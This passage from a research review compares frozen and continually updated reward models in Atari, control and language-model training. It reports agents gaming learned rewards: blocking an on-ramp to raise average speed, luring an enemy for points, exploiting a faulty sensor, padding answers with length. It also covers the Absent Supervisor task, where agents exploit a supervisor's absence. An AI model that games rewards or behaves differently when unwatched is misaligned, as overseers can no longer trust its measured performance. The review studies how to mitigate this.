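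The difference between online and frozen training is also a matter of degree. Agents trained for 1.2 million steps between batches of human labels in the online runs, and for 50 million steps in the frozen test. The experiments tested no interval between these two, so they don't show how long an agent can safely train without new labels. Labels became scarce late in the online runs, with only about 250 in the last 5 million steps, but the paper reports no lasting collapse there.

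Leike and colleagues were more cautious about online feedback in the same year. They cite both Atari experiments in its favour and agree that a better reward model would in principle solve reward gaming. But they call whether this can work in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They also note that an annotator can penalise an exploit only after the agent has tried it. In Atari the agent loses some points, but a robot might injure somebody the first time. They write that the agent would ideally help decide when it needs feedback, for instance when the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

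### Agents that did well on frozen rewards

The best counterexample from Atari is T-REX, a method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). T-REX learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, then trains a new agent on it without further feedback. The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The table shows the average score from the best of three runs, next to the outcome of the 2018 frozen test. The result for Montezuma's Revenge comes from a separate experiment with human demonstrations.

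| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Frozen test in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 1,332 | 3,336 | No collapse reported |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | No collapse reported |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | No collapse reported |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | No collapse reported |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | No collapse reported |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | No collapse reported |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Not tested |
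| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Score collapsed |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 | Score collapsed |

T-REX worked in the games where the 2018 agents had coped with a frozen reward model. It scored zero in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, two of the three games where they had not, and Brown and colleagues did not test the third, Private Eye. But the zeros may have a cause other than exploitation, since an agent can also score zero because it never learned to play. The T-REX agent had no demonstrations to imitate, and the 2018 agents also made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge without them. For Hero, Brown and colleagues suggest that the learned reward extrapolated poorly and that the game was too complex.

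Brown and colleagues used almost the same reward network as in 2018, but very different data. They recorded 12 full games by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by true score, which gave 66 comparisons between games. From these games they cut 6,000 pairs of excerpts, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the excerpt from the better game as preferable. That excerpt never started earlier in play than the other one, which encouraged the reward model to give more reward as the game progressed. The recordings ranged from bad to middling play, and a similar mix may have helped new agents in McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments.

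T-REX also trained its agents differently. It used PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from the agent's recent play, and squeezed every predicted reward into the range from 0 to 1. Its agents trained for 50 million game frames, compared with 200 million for the 2018 agents, so they had less time to find an exploit. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered.

The demonstrations were also poor, so beating the best one did not require strong play. In Pong, the T-REX agent lost on average, while the 2018 agent with online feedback won by 19 points. T-REX's reward model had learned to give high reward to long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies in the 2017 experiments. T-REX did beat the 2018 online agents in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, but this compares the best of three T-REX runs with the average of three runs of the 2018 agents.

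The reward model for Q\*bert predicted the true score badly on play outside the demonstrations, even though the Q\*bert score looks like the strongest result. The agent had found a trick that none of the demonstrations contained, which was to repeatedly lure an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board for a lot of points. This unexpected strategy earned a high predicted reward and also raised the true score, unlike the one in Hero, which lowered it.

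### Newer tests of retraining and freezing

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward function with a known flaw. In a traffic simulation, for example, the reward is the vehicles' average speed. The agent maximises it by using self-driving cars to block an on-ramp, which keeps other vehicles off the highway. The method learns a correction to this reward function from simulated preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, and updates the correction over several rounds.

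The researchers then trained new agents from scratch on the finished reward. The new agents came close to the best achievable performance in the traffic task, a pandemic-policy task and a task of giving insulin to a diabetes patient. When they trained for longer than the agents had during the repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. This would not have helped the new Atari agents, which trained for as long as the original ones.

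A repaired reward may be safer to reuse because the written part needs correcting in only a few situations. In the experiments, competing methods, including one based on the 2017 system, often became unstable as they collected more preferences, because small changes in the reward sometimes caused large changes in behaviour.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, report a case where freezing the reward model protected the agent. Their agents receive a reward signal with a loophole. In one task, a simulated running robot gets a bonus from a faulty speed sensor when it runs fast with its front close to the ground. The researchers fitted a reward model to data from before the agent had discovered the loophole, froze the model, and continued training the agent on it. In five of seven tasks, this agent did as well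 as one trained on the true reward. If the reward model had kept learning from the faulty signal, it would have started to reward the exploit.

The frozen reward model failed badly in a grid task called Absent Supervisor. The shortest path to the goal crosses a penalty cell, but the agent's reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The reward model's training data came from a version in which the supervisor was always present. In the full version the supervisor was absent half the time, and nine of the ten agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward.

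The result most like the Atari failures came from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In one of ten runs, the predicted reward rose far above any true reward the robot could have earned, while its real performance collapsed. The average over all the runs barely changed, which makes it more important to know how many of the runs in the 2018 paper collapsed.

These agents had already trained before the freeze, so the experiment is closer than the 2018 one to freezing a reward model while its original agent trains on it. However, the reward model learned from numerical rewards, which give much more information about timing than preferences between clips do.

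### Fixed and updated reward models for language models

Language model researchers usually call this problem overoptimization, which means training against a learned reward past the point where real performance starts to fall. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Written answers have no true score, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a substitute, much as the Atari researchers used a synthetic oracle. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model, trained a smaller reward model on those labels, and then trained a language model against the smaller reward model. They found that more labels and larger learned reward models reduced overoptimization.

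*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same approach to compare one round of labelling with four. In each round, the gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model, then used it to train the language model. They used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text, to measure how far the language model had moved from its starting point. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

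Keeping all the old labels worked best, and the Atari system also did this. But the collapse disappeared even when each reward model used only the newest labels, so labels on more recent answers were enough to prevent it, without increasing the number of labels.

In these successful runs, the researchers reset the language model to its starting point before every round. Each round was therefore a small version of the frozen test, in which a restarted model trained on a fixed reward learned from an earlier model's answers. Restarting helped here. When the researchers continued with the previous round's model instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of randomness in its answers. The online Atari agents did recover from their temporary drops, perhaps because they kept training on the demonstrations.

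Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) make a closer comparison of frozen and updated rewards in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their reward model is a simple classifier trained to distinguish expert answers from the language model's own, using eight features such as helpfulness, topic and length. It needs no preference labels. In one run they froze the classifier, and in a matching run they kept refitting it to the language model's latest answers. Both runs started from a language model that had already been trained on the expert answers.

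| | Frozen reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length at the end (tokens) | 1,480 | About 648 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The expert answers averaged 532 tokens. At first, longer answers were more likely to come from the experts, so the frozen classifier rewarded length, and the model's answers grew far longer than any the experts had written. By the end, the classifier rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own in about 92% of comparisons. The model had beaten the original in 79.0% of comparisons before this training, which made it considerably worse.

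When the researchers left length out of the features, the frozen reward did almost as well as the updated one, with win rates of 83.7% and 84.6%. Updating had mattered because the reward included length, which the model could easily exploit.

New labels may not be enough to stop subtler exploits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, the predicted reward kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They then had another language model read the answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. With these penalties, the models could train for longer and performed better. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained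 the reward model on the bad habits they had found, which suggests that retraining had not fully solved the problem.

In both the language-model and Atari results, predicted reward can keep rising after real quality has started to fall, and feedback on current behaviour reduces the damage. But a reward model for language usually gives one score to a whole answer, so it can't make the timing error that rewarded near misses in Hero. Exploits tend instead to rely on the model's preference for certain features of the text, such as length, and researchers can sometimes remove the feature responsible.

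The damage is also harder to measure in language models. The Atari score is exact, while Wolf and colleagues and Wiliński and colleagues both used another model to judge quality. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of their improvement may reflect the judge model's bias toward certain styles or lengths.
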